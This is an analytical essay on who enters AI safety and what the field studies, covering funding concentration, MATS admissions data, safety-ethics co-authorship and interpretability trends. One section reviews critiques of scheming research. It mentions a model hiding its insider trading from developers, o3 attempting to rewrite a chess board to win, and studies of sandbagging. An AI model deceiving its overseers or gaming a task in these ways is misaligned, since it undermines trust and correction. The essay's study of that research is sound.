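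Rivera's résumés differed in several ways at once, so she could not measure how much a hobby hurt a candidate's chances. The firms she studied were also unusually free to hire people they liked. They recruited from elite universities and trained new staff themselves, and people there often told her that the work was "not rocket science". An AI safety team that needs someone who can train a large model has fewer candidates to choose from, so it has less room to hire on personal taste. But Rivera's evaluators wanted colleagues they could be friends with because they worked nights and weekends together, and many Bay Area safety researchers mix work and friendship in the same way.

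### One very large funder

Fellowships, grants and non-profit salaries in AI safety mostly depend on donors, and Coefficient Giving is by far the largest. It gave about $409 million in 2025 from its two funds for AI and other catastrophic risks, roughly 70 per cent of the total from the funders listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026). Longview Philanthropy came next, with about $60 million. Coefficient's share would fall to about 54 per cent in 2026 on the bulletin's estimates, even though it expects to more than double its giving to $1 billion. Both shares are rough, because some of Coefficient's money goes to other risks and several of the figures are guesses.

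Some of the smaller funders are tied to Coefficient through a shared donor. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2026 round. He also backs Lightcone Commons, a new fund that Oliver Habryka of LessWrong announced in July. Its fifteen evaluators include Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander and Habryka, so some of the rationalist community's best-known members help decide where about $45 million goes.

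Transformer criticised the close ties between the field's funders and its researchers, even though Coefficient is its own main funder.

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that relying on one funder makes an organisation's survival depend on a single programme officer, whose blind spots everyone then shares. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" He admits that new foundations might add little variety if they hire the same sort of people, and that with more funders, a harmful project is more likely to find one willing to fund it. He advises donors for a living and runs a small fund, so he would gain if donors spread their money more widely.

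It is unclear how much this concentration affects who enters the field. Six of the thirteen funders in Manifund's table take general applications, and they account for only about 8 per cent of the giving expected in 2026. Coefficient runs some open calls but usually finds its grantees through its own research. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder, does not answer most proposals. Someone the funders don't know can therefore apply directly for only a small part of the money, but can still benefit from the rest if a grantee organisation advertises a job.

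In September 2026 Coefficient handed its programme for people changing careers to BlueDot, so newcomers have a new place to apply. BlueDot's transition grants generally start at $20,000, and decisions take 12 days on average. Much of the money still comes from Coefficient, which had already given BlueDot $25.6 million over three years.

### The cost of getting ready

For autumn 2026, MATS paid fellows $5,000 a month and covered their housing, meals and travel. It preferred fellows to live in Berkeley or London but considered remote participation for exceptional candidates.

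The expense therefore comes mainly before and after the fellowship. Reviewers look for earlier publications, which applicants outside a university may have to write without pay. For summer 2026, MATS closed applications on 18 January and planned to announce decisions between mid-March and early April. Applicants had to wait about two months to learn whether they had a place, while keeping their summer free. More than a quarter of that round's applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, which means that many people go through this more than once. After the fellowship, a $20,000 transition grant is worth four months of the MATS stipend, but recipients have to pay their own rent.

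All this favours people with savings or parents who can help them, and newcomers need even more resources because the field is concentrated in the Bay Area and London. They do not, however, need to spend a lot of time on introductory courses. In MATS's data, the number of kinds of AI safety activity applicants had taken part in hardly predicted whether mentors ranked them.

### Researchers and everybody else

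Clay's main complaint is that nearly all programmes for newcomers look for researchers, although leaders in the field widely agree that the greatest shortage is not of researchers. The leaders in the Rethink Priorities survey support the second claim. Asked which skills it would be most valuable to recruit over the next five years, they gave leadership and strategy an average of 6.8 out of 7. They also rated management, knowledge of government and media experience highly, and most technical skills lower. But the question was about EA as a whole, and the organisers had invited some of the 25 leaders for their work in communications and fundraising.

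The employers MATS interviewed a year later were closer to AI safety, and they still wanted researchers. For technical jobs they strongly preferred people who could run experiments quickly within an existing line of work. They also reported growing demand for people who manage projects or turn research into policy, and said that many candidates for governance jobs did not understand how government works from the inside. These findings are compatible with the leaders' ratings, because an organisation may value its director most and still need only one director and ten researchers.

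MATS leans towards technical research. At most 37 of its 126 offers for summer 2026 (29 per cent) went to people who had chosen either of its two governance tracks, while 80,000 Hours estimates that policy, advocacy and related work employs about 45 per cent of the field. Applicants to the main experimental track had a 6.4 per cent chance of an offer, compared with 3.8 per cent for policy and strategy. MATS's *Does the policy/governance rubric work?* says that even policy applicants are scored on research skill, alongside analytical communication. A research fellowship naturally picks researchers, so this is a problem only if, as Clay says, there are few other ways in. In autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field.

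Clay also argues that former research fellows can more easily prove they are value-aligned when they apply for other jobs. A manager at a shipping company might worry about AI as much as a MATS fellow does and be better at running a safety non-profit, but the fellow can point to months spent among people the employer knows. If the fellow gets the job for that reason, a cultural filter has kept the manager out. Clay has no figures on how often this happens.

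### How much is plain scarcity?

Most capable applicants would fail to get into MATS even if culture played no part. Suppose 600 applicants would do well there, half with friends in the field (insiders) and half without (outsiders). A fair process would give each group 63 of the 126 places and reject the other 237, or 79 per cent. If mentors instead favoured insiders two to one, 84 insiders and 42 outsiders would get in. The programme would then reject 258 capable outsiders, only 21 more than under the fair process, so the bias would account for about one in twelve of those rejections.

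A rejected outsider would therefore usually be wrong to blame the culture, even in a programme that clearly favoured insiders. Yet two thirds of the fellows would be insiders, which would affect who went on to lead the field. Comparing the acceptance rates of different groups is a better way to detect such a bias than relying on accounts from disappointed applicants.

MATS's *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?* reports that, over four cohorts, 8.2 per cent of men and 7.8 per cent of women who gave their gender passed the mentors' bar. That gap is small enough to be due to chance. The shortage of women among MATS fellows therefore seems to arise mostly when people decide whether to apply. Similar pass rates could still hide some bias if only unusually strong women applied.

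Chance also plays a large part in who gets a place. MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared applications with mentors' later ratings in three cohorts of 55 to 67 fellows. Everything measured in the applications explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings respectively, and the paper describes fine distinctions among the best applicants as "largely guesswork". Results also depend on who else applies, as *Capacity constraints make admissions processes less predictable* sets out formally for university admissions. The same person can therefore be rejected one year and accepted the next without having improved.

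But scarcity can give culture more influence. Rivera chose to study elite firms partly because earlier research had found that cultural traits stand out most when candidates differ little in quality. A mentor with five excellent applicants for one place may pick the person whose way of talking feels familiar.

Grants and jobs are similarly scarce. In a $1 million round run by grantmaking.ai, a project housed at Manifund, reviewers endorsed 91 of 581 applications, but only 33 received money. The leaders whom Rethink Priorities surveyed valued filling a junior post at about $272,000 on average, and hiring their first choice rather than their second at about $89,000. By that estimate, the runner-up would have provided about two thirds of the value.

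A shortage of mentors does not fully explain why MATS has so few places. For winter 2024–25, 87 would-be mentors asked MATS for a total of 223 fellows, when it expected to take 80. MATS would not have wanted all of those mentors, but many of them had time for fellows the programme had no room to accept.

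## Does the filter narrow what alignment research studies?

Favoring insiders for a fellowship's places changes its research only if the outsiders would have studied something else. Critics of AI safety's culture believe they would have. They argue that the community selects similar people, that similar people think alike, and that a field whose members think alike studies too few things. Any of these claims could be wrong. People with similar backgrounds may disagree, and people who agree on almost everything may still divide the work among many methods.

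A field can also narrow for reasons unrelated to who joined it. Some experiments cost far less than others, a few funders pay for most of the work, and companies control what their staff publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff there combed through research papers, and that this "definitely shapes what projects people are even willing to take on".

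### Do alignment researchers think alike?

Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, described in 2024 how the community produces what it regards as knowledge. They examined web forums and careers advice, forecasts of AI progress, research papers, and prize competitions, and argue that these reinforce one another. They also argue that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and the risk of extinction have merged into a single "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of establishing facts. They imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, follows debates on the forums and goes to work on language models at a technology company. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on the same forums.

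Such a student could easily end up thinking like everyone else in the field, through socialisation as much as selection. But Ahmed and her colleagues did not compare AI safety with another field, and a young chemist also gets her reading, careers advice and prizes from people who cite one another. They explain how members might come to agree, but did not measure how much members agree.

AE Studio's 2024 survey of about 125 alignment researchers measured agreement and found that their views varied more than they expected. They predicted that their colleagues would see safety research as incompatible with work on making AI more capable, but most did not. They also wrongly predicted that most would expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, within five years. A newcomer who relied on members' impressions would therefore think the field more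 uniform than it was.

They did, however, predict one another's views on what to study very accurately. They correctly expected the most support for interpretability and for evaluations, which test what AI models can and will do, and less for theory. They generally doubted that current research covered the plausible approaches well or was on course to solve alignment before AGI arrived. More than 55 per cent wanted the field to be more multidisciplinary. In written answers, some described the community as small, insular and too heavily influenced by a few thinkers.

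These complaints carry some weight because they come from insiders, but they are ambiguous. Researchers might say that coverage is poor because they think good ideas are being ignored, or because they think nobody has had a good idea yet. AE Studio also has an interest in the result, since it pursues neglected approaches itself, and it used a language model to summarise the written answers.

The survey has some evidence that researchers' views vary with gender, personality and moral values. Women were more likely than men to want a multidisciplinary field. They were slightly less likely to see alignment as a matter of controlling AI rather than coexisting with it, or to think that it requires a background such as computer science or mathematics. These gender comparisons are based on about a dozen women. Scores for personality and moral values also predicted researchers' opinions significantly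 better than chance. How much a person valued liberty was the most informative score for predicting support for a pause in AI development.

A larger share of women might change the field's average opinion very little, even if men and women hold different views. Suppose that 60 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men favour some neglected approach. If one researcher in ten is a woman, 42 per cent of the field favours it. If women's share rises to 28 per cent, as among leading American AI authors, the figure becomes about 46 per cent. But average opinion doesn't determine which topics researchers study, and three or four newcomers can be enough to start a new line of work.

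### The gap between safety and ethics

Many people who study the harms of AI don't belong to the alignment community. Researchers in AI ethics, for example, work on discrimination, privacy and accountability, mostly in systems already in use. They would count as part of AI safety if the field included any research that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that this definition conflicts with how safety researchers talk about their own work.

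*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) measured how often safety and ethics researchers write papers together. Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 6,442 using 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, followed by a check with a language model. They classified papers that matched only safety keywords as pure safety, those that matched only ethics keywords as pure ethics, and the rest as mixed. They then labeled authors based on their papers. Their co-author network includes the 4,564 people with at least two papers.

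Their main measure is homophily, the share of ties that stay within one group:

H = (SS + EE) / (SS + EE + SE),

where SS is the number of ties between two safety authors, EE the number between two ethics authors, and SE the number that cross. They report an H of 83.1 per cent. Of every 100 ties, about 47 joined two safety authors, 36 joined two ethics authors and 17 crossed. If the same people had chosen partners without regard to field, about 51 ties in 100 would have stayed within a group.

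The figure exaggerates the divide, however. Roytburg and Miller classed 51 per cent of these authors as mixed, but their published percentages are exactly consistent only if everyone belongs to one of two groups. The calculation therefore seems to have left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to a side. The labelling method also produces some homophily automatically, because the keywords in a shared paper count towards each co-author's label, so people who write together tend to get similar labels. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels at random, but shuffling breaks the link between shared papers and labels, so it can't be used to measure how much of the homophily came from that link.

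They also find that a small elite connects the two fields. In their abstract they attribute more than 85 per cent of the bridging connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their results are about authors, the best-connected 5 per cent of whom lie on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. The figure is still 86.4 per cent when the safety and ethics labels are shuffled, because a few prolific people link almost everyone in this network, whatever their subject.

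Co-authorship distances suggest a real but modest gap between safety and ethics researchers. A chain of at most five co-authorships connects 16.9 per cent of safety-ethics pairs, compared with 21.5 per cent when the field labels are assigned at random. But such a chain connects only 15 per cent of pairs in which both people work on ethics, so by this measure ethics researchers are slightly closer to safety researchers than to one another.

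The two groups could be separate simply because they study different topics. Someone who audits hiring software and someone who studies how a model does arithmetic have little reason to write a paper together, even if they get along. To find a cultural barrier, a researcher would have to check whether people who work on the same problem, such as explaining a model's decisions, still collaborate mainly within their own group.

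The study also covers only peer-reviewed conferences, and much of the alignment community publishes elsewhere. In 2023 David Krueger listed the reasons safety researchers outside universities had given him for avoiding such venues: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and were too busy. The most insular researchers may therefore be missing from the network. The study's safety keywords, however, include general terms such as "testing" and "interpretability", which bring in many people who have never read LessWrong.

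### Studying people as well as models

Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, asked researchers which kinds of evidence they value. They surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics, 32 of them technical researchers, and interviewed 17. Respondents rated several methods of studying four risks, some with human participants, such as testing a safeguard on users, and some without, such as building an automated benchmark.

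Bo and colleagues' published estimates let readers calculate how strongly each group preferred methods with human participants. A negative number means the group preferred the alternatives.

| Kind of risk | Sociotechnical researchers | Technical researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and current | 0.74 | 0.42 |
| Serious and in the future | 0.41 | 0.09 |
| Less serious and current | 0.36 | 0.04 |
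| Less serious and in the future | 0.03 | −0.29 |

Technical researchers valued studies of people less than sociotechnical researchers, who study AI together with the people and institutions that use it. They still preferred such studies for serious risks that already exist. They were nearly indifferent when considering risks such as human extinction, which is reasonable because user studies can't test extinction. They also collaborated across disciplines less often than sociotechnical researchers.

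Bo and colleagues asked what stopped people from doing research with human participants. On a scale from 0 to 4, respondents rated lack of time (2.6) and lack of money (2.3) highest, while a preference for not doing such work got 1.3. One interviewee estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000, and another had abandoned a $300,000 study of people using AI after losing a grant. This suggests that the shortage of such studies is mostly not due to researchers' preferences.

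Still, some interviewees describe a cultural filter on topics. One technical researcher in a theoretical group avoided studies of people because "people will think I am just here because I'm a woman". A doctoral student planned to slip human questions into a thesis that would look like ordinary AI research to a supervisor interested in benchmarks. Both were already in the field, so counting who enters would not detect the pressure that their groups' ideas of serious work put on what they studied.

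Most respondents were attendees of a conference that deliberately brings safety and ethics together, so the survey probably missed the technical researchers least interested in studying people. The gap between technical and other researchers may be wider than the survey found.

### How concentrated is the research?

Counting papers by topic measures narrowness more directly than asking researchers about it. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of these, 2,182 were about AI safety in the narrow sense of aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems. Three topics made up 72 per cent of those 2,182 papers: interpretability with 35 per cent, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) with 19 per cent, and alignment training with 18 per cent.

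Whether 72 per cent is a lot depends on the comparison. In AI ethics, the three largest topics made up 60 per cent of Silva's papers. One can compare the whole spread with the effective number of topics,

N = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …),

where each *s* is one topic's share of the papers. Ten equal topics give an N of 10, and a field with a single topic has an N of 1. Silva's counts give 4.9 for safety and 7.3 for ethics. So safety is more concentrated, but some of the difference comes from how Silva drew the categories, which treat interpretability as one topic and divide fairness into three.

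Some critics trace the field's priorities to its intellectual roots. In 2024 Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres grouped seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, rationalism and effective altruism, under the acronym TESCREAL. They argued that these movements inherited ideas about ranking people by intelligence from early eugenics. Silva builds on this argument to explain why only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mention race and none names Black communities. Part of that result comes from Silva's definitions, which assign most research on social bias to ethics. A separate check avoids this problem by counting papers focused on race regardless of field. Only 3 of those 254 papers used the vocabulary of safety to describe the harm.

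That is good evidence that safety researchers seldom treat racial harm as their subject, but much weaker evidence about why. Harm to minorities already had a research field with its own conferences, and scientists often leave a subject to the people who are working on it. Worry about uncontrollable machines is also older than the movements that Gebru and Torres blame for its influence. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* quotes a warning about it from a 1960 essay by the mathematician Norbert Wiener.

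Conference papers about catastrophe are also rare, though one would expect many if the founders' beliefs dictated the research. Silva found only 28 on scheming, biological risk, controlling untrustworthy models and testing for dangerous capabilities, or 1.3 per cent of the safety papers. More of this work appears on forums and company websites, which Silva did not count. But the large topics at conferences are ones that an AI company with no interest in the far future would also want studied.

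### The rush into mechanistic interpretability

Mechanistic interpretability is the standard example of too many people doing the same thing. It tries to explain a model's behaviour by working out what its internal parts do. According to Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, the field grew from a handful of people to hundreds in five years. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a dataset posted on LessWrong in 2026, counts about 34 papers on it in 2020 and 657 in 2025.

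*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025) argued that years of effort had produced little insight into how AI behaves. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has blamed enthusiasm for the field on "the sentiments of Anthropic leadership and associated grantmakers". Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe gave more practical reasons in 2024: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." Researchers who had studied language models for years complained to the publication Transformer that newcomers ignored mainstream conferences and so kept reinventing existing methods.

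The numbers don't clearly support part of this charge. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found only about $1 million in grants earmarked for interpretability, so it's not clear that philanthropists paid for the boom. Salaries at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which don't appear in lists of grants, may have contributed more. Interpretability also didn't clearly outgrow the rest of the field. Its papers multiplied by 19 between 2020 and 2025, while all the safety papers in Silva's count multiplied by 38. The two counts use different sources, but Silva also found that conference papers on safety had shifted from understanding models towards attacking and constraining them.

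Interpretability enthusiasts also had their own reasons for favoring the topic. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in 2025 that besides making AI safer, interpretability could meet legal demands for explanations and help scientists learn from models that predict protein structures. AE Studio suspects that researchers liked the topic because it offers quick, measurable and prestigious results, which would attract almost any young scientist.

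The recent history of interpretability research is useful evidence about groupthink, because a closed group should be slow to admit a mistake. In 2023 a LessWrong user posted *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, a long attack on the field from inside the community. In March 2025 a team at Google DeepMind gave lower priority to its leading technique, sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many separate features. Later that year the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to reverse-engineer whole models. It would now choose problems that matter for safety and judge its methods by their performance on test tasks.

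Neel Nanda, who leads the team, gave his reasons in a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025). He cited Anthropic's work on whether a model can tell that someone is testing it, in which a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity had worked better than complex methods. He told 80,000 Hours that safety needs a portfolio of methods and that he had become "a big convert to probes", which are simple detectors that researchers train on a model's internal activity. He now thinks the most ambitious version of the field is "probably dead".

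Nanda, one of the field's founders, publicly changed his mind within a few years, which members of a captive field rarely do. Critics can fairly reply that hundreds of people had already spent years on the ambitious version. They could also point out that his change of direction may start another rush, since he called on other researchers to follow.

Interpretability has also become a subject that the alignment community and outside academics work on together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) has contributors from AI companies and safety non-profits as well as academics from Harvard, MIT and Northeastern. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025), by a group of philosophers and computer scientists in Copenhagen, calls for philosophers to help clarify the field's concepts and refine its methods.

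### Scheming and the talking apes

The other alleged case concerns how researchers interpret their results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. An AI system schemes if it covertly and strategically pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Summerfield and Luettgau's team works at the UK government's AI Security Institute, so the comparison comes from within the wider field.

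The ape researchers raised their animals almost as children and collected striking anecdotes, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with his chimpanzee, Nim, and counted the signs. He found that trainers had prompted Nim without noticing, and that Nim's longest sentence was a string of repeated requests for an orange. Nim had probably learned that signing at random eventually brought food.

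Summerfield and colleagues see similar faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and language that credits models with human motives. In one well-known study of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers instructed the model to give wrong answers, so the result may show only that models follow instructions. Other experiments give a model two conflicting goals inside a sinister story, then report that it sometimes pursues the wrong one. A model might be just as inconsistent when choosing between two desserts, which would not cause concern.

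They also offer a social explanation. They say most of the papers came from a small set of overlapping authors in a "tight-knit community" that expects superintelligence soon, which creates a risk of "groupthink". This explanation doesn't meet the standard they set for others, because they did not count how many authors overlap or check whether people outside the community design better experiments. They acknowledge that researchers in other areas, including the social harms of AI, also report selectively. As far as they could tell, none of the main scheming papers they discuss had passed peer review, so haste could explain the same faults.

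The researchers they criticise had answered some of these points in their papers. The team that ran an experiment in which a model hid its insider trading called the result an existence proof and declined to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. That defence has some force, because one clear case is enough to show that a model can deceive its developers, though estimating how often it does so needs controls and careful counting. Apollo Research, a non-profit that tests models, warned at the start of its note on whether a model can detect tests that the analysis was "less rigorous than our standard for a published paper". Others then cited such notes as firmer evidence than they were.

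Summerfield and colleagues also accept some of the findings. They agree that OpenAI's o3 model tried to cheat at chess, because it attempted to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games. They credit the field with openly sharing data and code, and note that more of its papers now include control conditions. Their criticism applies to experiments published by mid-2025 and leaves open whether later models scheme.

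Outside checks are one remedy for groupthink, and they may be rare in alignment research. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, audit or test of its main claim. Nine of the ten discussed their limitations properly. Navaie coded the papers alone, and the sample is so small that the true share with an independent check could be as high as 28 per cent. It also isn't clear that alignment research is worse than other parts of machine learning without the same count for them.

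### Why similar people might get stuck

A 2004 model by Lu Hong and Scott Page is a major source of the belief that like-minded groups solve problems badly. They arranged 2,000 points in a ring and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. Each simulated problem-solver had three step sizes, such as 3, 7 and 12. It checked the points at those distances ahead, moved whenever it found a higher value, and stopped when none of its steps helped. Hong and Page then compared a team of the ten best solvers with a team of ten chosen at random. Team members took turns, each starting where the last had stopped. The random team reached slightly higher values on average, because the best solvers had similar steps and got stuck in the same places.

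Suppose the best method solves 40 per cent of problems. Ten researchers who all use it will still solve 40 per cent, while ten researchers with unrelated methods that each solve only 15 per cent will together solve about 80 per cent (1 − 0.85¹⁰). This advantage depends on the methods being unrelated, and it disappears if all ten fail on the same hard problems.

In 2014 the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem Hong and Page had built on their model was trivial, because its assumptions nearly guarantee its conclusion. The theorem assumes that for any imperfect answer, someone in the pool can improve on it, and it allows the team of the "best" to consist of copies of a single solver. It then shows little more than that a whole pool of people can beat many copies of one person. Thompson also argued that the simulation showed the benefits of randomness, which is not what people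 usually mean by diversity.

Later simulations by Patrick Grim and colleagues narrowed the claim further by showing that teams of experts could beat random ones on smoother rings, where nearby points have similar values and skill at one problem carries over to the next. Expertise surely carries over to some extent in alignment research, so the model is a poor argument for choosing researchers without regard to skill. The model also doesn't directly concern gender or nationality. A man and a woman who trained in the same laboratory might have the same three steps, while an ethnographer would bring different ones.

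Kevin Zollman's 2007 model of communication among scientists fits the alignment community better. The scientists choose between two methods, one of which is slightly better, though nobody knows which. Each scientist uses the method that currently looks better to her, and updates her opinion on her own results and those of her contacts. When everyone sees everyone else's results, the group settles on a method faster than a less connected group would, but more often picks the worse one. A run of bad luck with the better method discourages everyone at once, and after they all stop using it, they get no new results that could reveal the mistake.

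Suppose that a new method succeeds 60 per cent of the time and the old one 50 per cent. In ten trials, the new method has about a one in six chance of succeeding four times or fewer. If the whole field relies on those ten trials and gives up, it loses the better method. If five groups that don't talk to each other each run ten trials, the chance that all five get results that poor is about one in 8,000. However, isolated groups also take longer to abandon bad ideas. Sarita Rosenstock and colleagues (2017) found that sparse communication helps only when the methods are close in quality or data are scarce.

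Alignment looks like a hard problem in that sense, because no one can yet observe whether a method would control an AI far more intelligent than people. Many alignment researchers also share a forum, offices and friends, so a discouraging result can reach most of them in a day. On Zollman's reasoning, this close contact should worry them more than their shared tastes do. On the same model, the gap between safety and ethics looks less harmful than Roytburg and Miller suppose, because two groups of researchers who rarely talk to each other are unlikely to abandon the same good idea at the same time.

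### A question that most academics dismissed

Defenders of the community can use Zollman's model too. In 2010 Zollman showed that stubborn belief can protect an unpopular method much as isolation does. According to Transformer, AI safety researchers worked almost alone for close to a decade. Yudkowsky and his early readers might have dropped the subject if they had cared more about academic opinion. Because the group rewarded unwelcome conclusions and looked down on conventional credentials, it was well placed to keep asking whether machines might escape human control.

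This is probably the best argument for the filter, but it benefits from hindsight. Many insulated groups have held on to a question that experts dismissed, and the experts were usually right to dismiss it. People remember the group whose subject became important. Zollman also found that scientists who are both stubborn and isolated can cling to a bad method almost indefinitely.

The community was also less isolated than this story suggests, since Bostrom and Russell were allies at leading universities. Its isolation helped sustain the question more than any particular answer to it. The early researchers mostly tried to work out mathematically how an ideal agent would reason. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* records philosophy, strategy and theory of this kind in 67 per cent of events from 2005 to 2013 and in 6 per cent from 2024 to mid-2026. The first figure covers only nine events, and the dataset's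 compiler searched recent years more thoroughly, but the decline is hardly in doubt. Experiments on neural networks, which depended on skills from mainstream machine learning, took over. In 2024 Yudkowsky's own institute turned from technical research to communications and policy.

Alignment no longer needs such protection. Safety papers rose from 0.5 per cent of papers at the ten conferences Silva studied in 2020 to 6.4 per cent in 2025, when they overtook ethics papers. The ideas now most at risk of being abandoned early are those that alignment researchers themselves rate low, such as theoretical work. A newcomer who pursues them has to persuade mentors and funders who mostly prefer something else.

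## Can the filter be changed, and at what cost?

Most attempts to widen entry to AI safety have created new ways to join without changing the culture of LessWrong and EA. Some lead to the usual research jobs, while others, such as protest groups and church networks, lead to campaigning and attract people who would never read the Sequences. Organisers usually publish how many people came, but hardly any have checked whether those people would otherwise have stayed away.

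### Courses without the EA name

A student who worries about AI can now often join a university AI safety group that doesn't call itself effective altruist. Kairos, which split off from CEA, provides most of the support for these groups. A different name might have helped the student who mistook the EA group for a religious society, but only if the welcome was different too. Nobody seems to have compared who joins AI safety groups with who joins EA groups on the same campus.

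Online courses have grown much faster. BlueDot Impact began in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge, taught its first AI safety course to 400 people in 2022, and had trained more than 10,000 by 2026. A course that anyone can take from home removes some obstacles, including the need to know a member. It is much less clear how many graduates enter the field. BlueDot has advertised that a quarter of them get "impactful roles" within six months. A quarter of 10,000 is 2,500 people, more than twice the full-time AI safety workforce that 80,000 Hours estimated for 2025. Either "impactful roles" include many jobs outside AI safety, or the figure applies to a much smaller group of graduates.

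Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, criticised BlueDot for giving no definition or denominator for that figure. A professional evaluator new to AI safety, she audited 17 of the field's training programmes. None had published a comparison with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their claims. She also noted that 30 per cent of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that keen might well have entered the field without the programme.

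### People with jobs and families

People with a mortgage in Melbourne can't easily take a full-time fellowship in Berkeley. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline* (Gardner-Challis and Castaing, 2025) describes a part-time course that organisers in Australia ran for such people on 14 Saturdays in early 2025. The organisers accepted 21 of 46 applicants, and 19 finished. Volunteer staff and free venues helped keep the cost to about A$900 per participant. On average, participants put their chance of finishing the same material alone at 42 per cent. By the time of the report, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had found part-time work in AI safety.

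That is a good result for the money, and it shows that a different timetable can suit people whom residential programmes exclude. But timetables are mostly a practical obstacle rather than a cultural one, and the organisers didn't report how many participants already had friends in the field.

MATS has wanted older recruits for years. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023), who helps to run the programme, wrote on its behalf that about 10 per cent of its fellows were postdoctoral researchers and that he wanted more. He added that MATS relied on the AI safety community to reach such people, but that the community didn't seem to be doing so. In a 2026 call for applicants, MATS said it looks for people whom "traditional pipelines might overlook", including researchers with no experience of machine learning and specialists in national security.

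The MATS selection process partly works against outsiders, because its scoring rule marks down research experience from distant fields. In May 2026 an internal MATS analysis recommended showing mentors which applicants had a referee at an AI safety organisation, even though such references added almost nothing to predictions of how fellows would perform. If mentors give these references more weight than they deserve, outsiders will find it harder to get in. The analysis also warned against expecting much better fellows from a new selection process alone, because the quality of the applicants matters more, which is an argument for putting the effort into influencing who applies.

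### More women are applying

MATS told AE Studio in 2024 that the falling ratio of men to women among MATS applicants seemed to indicate a large recent change in who was entering the field. AE Studio then found about five men per woman among the researchers in its sample with under six months' experience. That is consistent with such a change, but the group is tiny. About a quarter of the 125 researchers had less than a year's experience, and the ratio among them was about eight to one, so the five-to-one figure is based on at most three or four women.

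MATS's later figures are much better evidence. The ratio of men to women among applicants rose from 2.6 in summer 2024 to 3.0 in the next cohort, then fell in each of the next three, reaching 2.1 in summer 2026. As the ratio fell, the number of women who applied and gave their gender grew from 126 to 430, and the number of men from 377 to 918. Women now make up a larger share of MATS applicants than of leading American AI authors. However, more than a third of the summer 2026 applicants didn't state a gender, and MATS says it can't tell whether the trend came from its own efforts or from a change in the wider pool.

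For that round, MATS also hid some applicant details from reviewers. This partial blinding made no visible difference. Men and women had already been meeting the mentors' standard at about the same rate, and they still did (8.3 per cent of men and 7.0 per cent of women).

Removing names from applications may not help much even where a bias exists. In *Is Blinded Review Enough?*, Kolev, Fuentes-Medel and Murray (2019) studied research proposals that the Gates Foundation received between 2008 and 2017. Reviewers gave women's proposals lower scores even though they didn't know who had written them. Differences in wording explained the gap, but the topic and the applicant's record did not. Women used narrow, technical words more often, and reviewers preferred broad ones. If alignment mentors like a certain way of writing, hiding applicants' names won't change that preference.

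### Safety and ethics researchers in one room

Some conferences now invite both safety and ethics researchers, including the one where Bo and colleagues found most of their survey respondents. Their survey wasn't designed to show whether attending these conferences leads to more joint work.

Medical research offers better evidence that such meetings can work. Kevin Boudreau and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned scientists at a Harvard event to rooms for a 90-minute exchange of ideas. Two scientists who shared a room were 75 per cent more likely to apply for a grant together than two who didn't, though few pairs did so in either case. A safety and ethics conference could repeat this experiment cheaply by assigning people to discussion groups at random and counting joint papers two years later. The Harvard scientists had come looking for collaborators on related problems, so the effect might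 be smaller between fields that distrust each other.

### Protesters, pastors and parents

PauseAI, an international group that wants a treaty to halt the development of the most advanced AI, looks for volunteers who are willing to hand out flyers or write to a politician. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (2026), the group's leaders, da Rui and Fournes, reported about 200 volunteer applications a month and groups in more than 15 countries. Most of the early volunteers had never organised before. An Australian director of the group, a maths teacher who says he has no connections or technical skills, now meets politicians about the risk of extinction.

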